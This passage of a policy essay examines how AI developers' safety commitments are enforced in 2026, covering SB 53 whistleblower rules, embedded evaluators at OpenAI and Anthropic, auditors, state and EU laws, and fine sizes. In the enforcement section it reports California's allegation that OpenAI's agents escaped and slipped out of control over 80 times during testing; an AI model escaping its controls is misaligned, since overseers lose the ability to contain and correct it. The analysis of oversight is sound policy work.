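California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise in one can count as a breach. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

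OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) commits the company to protecting staff who raise concerns in good faith and requires managers to pass problems on promptly. AIWI called it the most comprehensive policy that a leading developer had published. At the time, Anthropic had published one covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

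These protections make it safer to speak up, but they don't let an employee hold back a model. They also don't help much when a framework is so loosely worded that the employee can't tell whether the company has broken it. Even protected employees may stay silent, as many nurses and doctors did in the hospital research described earlier, though they had little to lose by calling for help.

### Evaluators inside the company

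Outside testers have examined developers' models for years, usually on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

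After the Hugging Face breach, Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun working with that access by 15 October and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

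OpenAI announced four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of those two organisations' assessments. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

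| Evaluator and host | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with "employee-like" access | Its risk assessments, with some redactions if Anthropic requires them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
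| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule that it can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell the public that it declined.

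NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

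Embedded evaluators can strengthen detection and make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But the announced terms don't give them the power to declare that a model has reached a threshold, or to delay the model. They can publish a disagreement, but the company can still go ahead. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

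Transluce's restriction on unreleased models is a serious problem for if-then commitments. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical applies during development, when the model may exist only inside the company. If Transluce found signs that such a model was dangerous, it could not publish the results.

Transluce could, however, tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions. It can require safeguards or stop a release under agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware reached with OpenAI in 2025. An evaluator's finding could therefore lead to a halt if the committee chose to act on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, saw early warning signs that the nonprofit was exercising too little oversight.

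METR's work at Anthropic hints at what outsiders can achieve when a developer gives them access. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI progress. METR's assessment may have made that declaration harder to avoid, though Anthropic's duty to its investors could also explain it.

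### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also promised the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 that they would hire outside auditors. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

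By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker promise that an independent committee of the company's board "will aim" to meet by the same date to review compliance.

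The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire the auditors and write the internal standards. An auditor could still find that a company had not built a safeguard it claimed to have, which would help get the response ready. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the accord may add little to what OpenAI was already doing.

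### Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

SB 53 turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The act also bans misleading statements about compliance. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This gives a developer a reason to carry out a response it would rather skip. But the developer still chooses what goes into the framework, according to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who says "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

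A developer can also revise its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The act contains no waiting period, so a developer could apparently loosen its framework one day and release a model under the looser version the next. SB 53 therefore raises the penalty for breaking a commitment but does little to discourage a developer from revising it.

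New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, including the duty to comply with a published framework. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature originally passed would have allowed fines ten times as large.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Those audits should make breaches easier to detect. But the New York and Illinois laws both build on California's approach, so developers can probably also avoid a commitment under those laws by amending it first.

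The central duty in the European Union's AI Act applies whatever a company has promised. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write and implement a framework. If they change the framework, they must record what they changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

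A developer that deletes a promise to add safeguards is therefore still legally required to reduce the risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But this general duty doesn't specify the level of ability at which a developer must halt, so the Commission would have to argue for a threshold in each case.

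### How large the fines are

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, the company takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine in about 13 minutes.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
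| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 40 minutes |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of annual revenue, about $1.2 billion | 11 days |

A developer that delays a new model by a month can go on selling its existing models, so it wouldn't lose the whole month's revenue. But even a 1 percent drop in OpenAI's revenue for that month would be about $33 million, or 33 times the maximum fine for one violation in California. A state fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a developer's decision. The bad publicity, the investigation and the risk of a court order probably matter more. A fine at the European maximum could exceed the revenue lost to a short delay, though regulators rarely start with the largest penalty available.

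### Complaints and enforcement so far

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The first accusation, about GPT-5.3-Codex, depended on ambiguous wording, but a later one is simpler. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to assessing each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing any tiers.

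OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. On the public evidence, this complaint is stronger than the first, because anyone can check whether a system card contains the tiers.

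California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

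The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and continued testing despite signs that its models had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

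The lawsuit could do more than a fine under SB 53. The state is asking for an injunction, a court order that could force OpenAI to put safeguards in place before it continues certain tests. A public nuisance claim also depends on the danger a company creates, so a company can't avoid the claim by rewriting its framework. But the state acted after the harm, and a case like this can take years.

The US government has acted faster. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they became available again. This was stronger than any fine, and it didn't require Anthropic to declare anything.

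But the government was acting on its own judgement, not enforcing a developer's promise. In August, federal officials and developers reviewed a framework for evaluating models, which the officials declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. While the conditions are secret, the public and rival companies can't predict when the government will step in, and officials can change their minds without anyone noticing.

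### Whether legal force leads developers to promise less

If the law makes a developer keep its promises, the developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the climate targets that disappeared under tougher rules give some reason to expect that developers would do so.

The evidence from AI developers is suggestive but thin. OpenAI now has two frameworks. In the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that the older Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing risk and reflect the company's evolving practices, and that it may define catastrophic risk differently. The promise to halt at Critical is in the older framework, and the newer one's mitigation section has no equivalent. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for California and, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, dropped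 its pledge to pause.

Both have other explanations. A legal document has to follow the statute's definitions, which is a good reason to write it separately. Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the pledge in its voluntary policy. OpenAI also commits in its legal framework to assessing loss of control, which it doesn't do in its older framework. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

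The objection describes a real incentive, though nobody has shown that it has changed what developers promise. The objection applies mainly to laws like California's, under which the developer chooses the promise and the state enforces it. A legal minimum would weaken the incentive, because a company that promised less would still have to meet the minimum. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would set one, with compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Lawmakers would then have to write the conditions, and they would have the same difficulty measuring dangerous abilities that developers have had.
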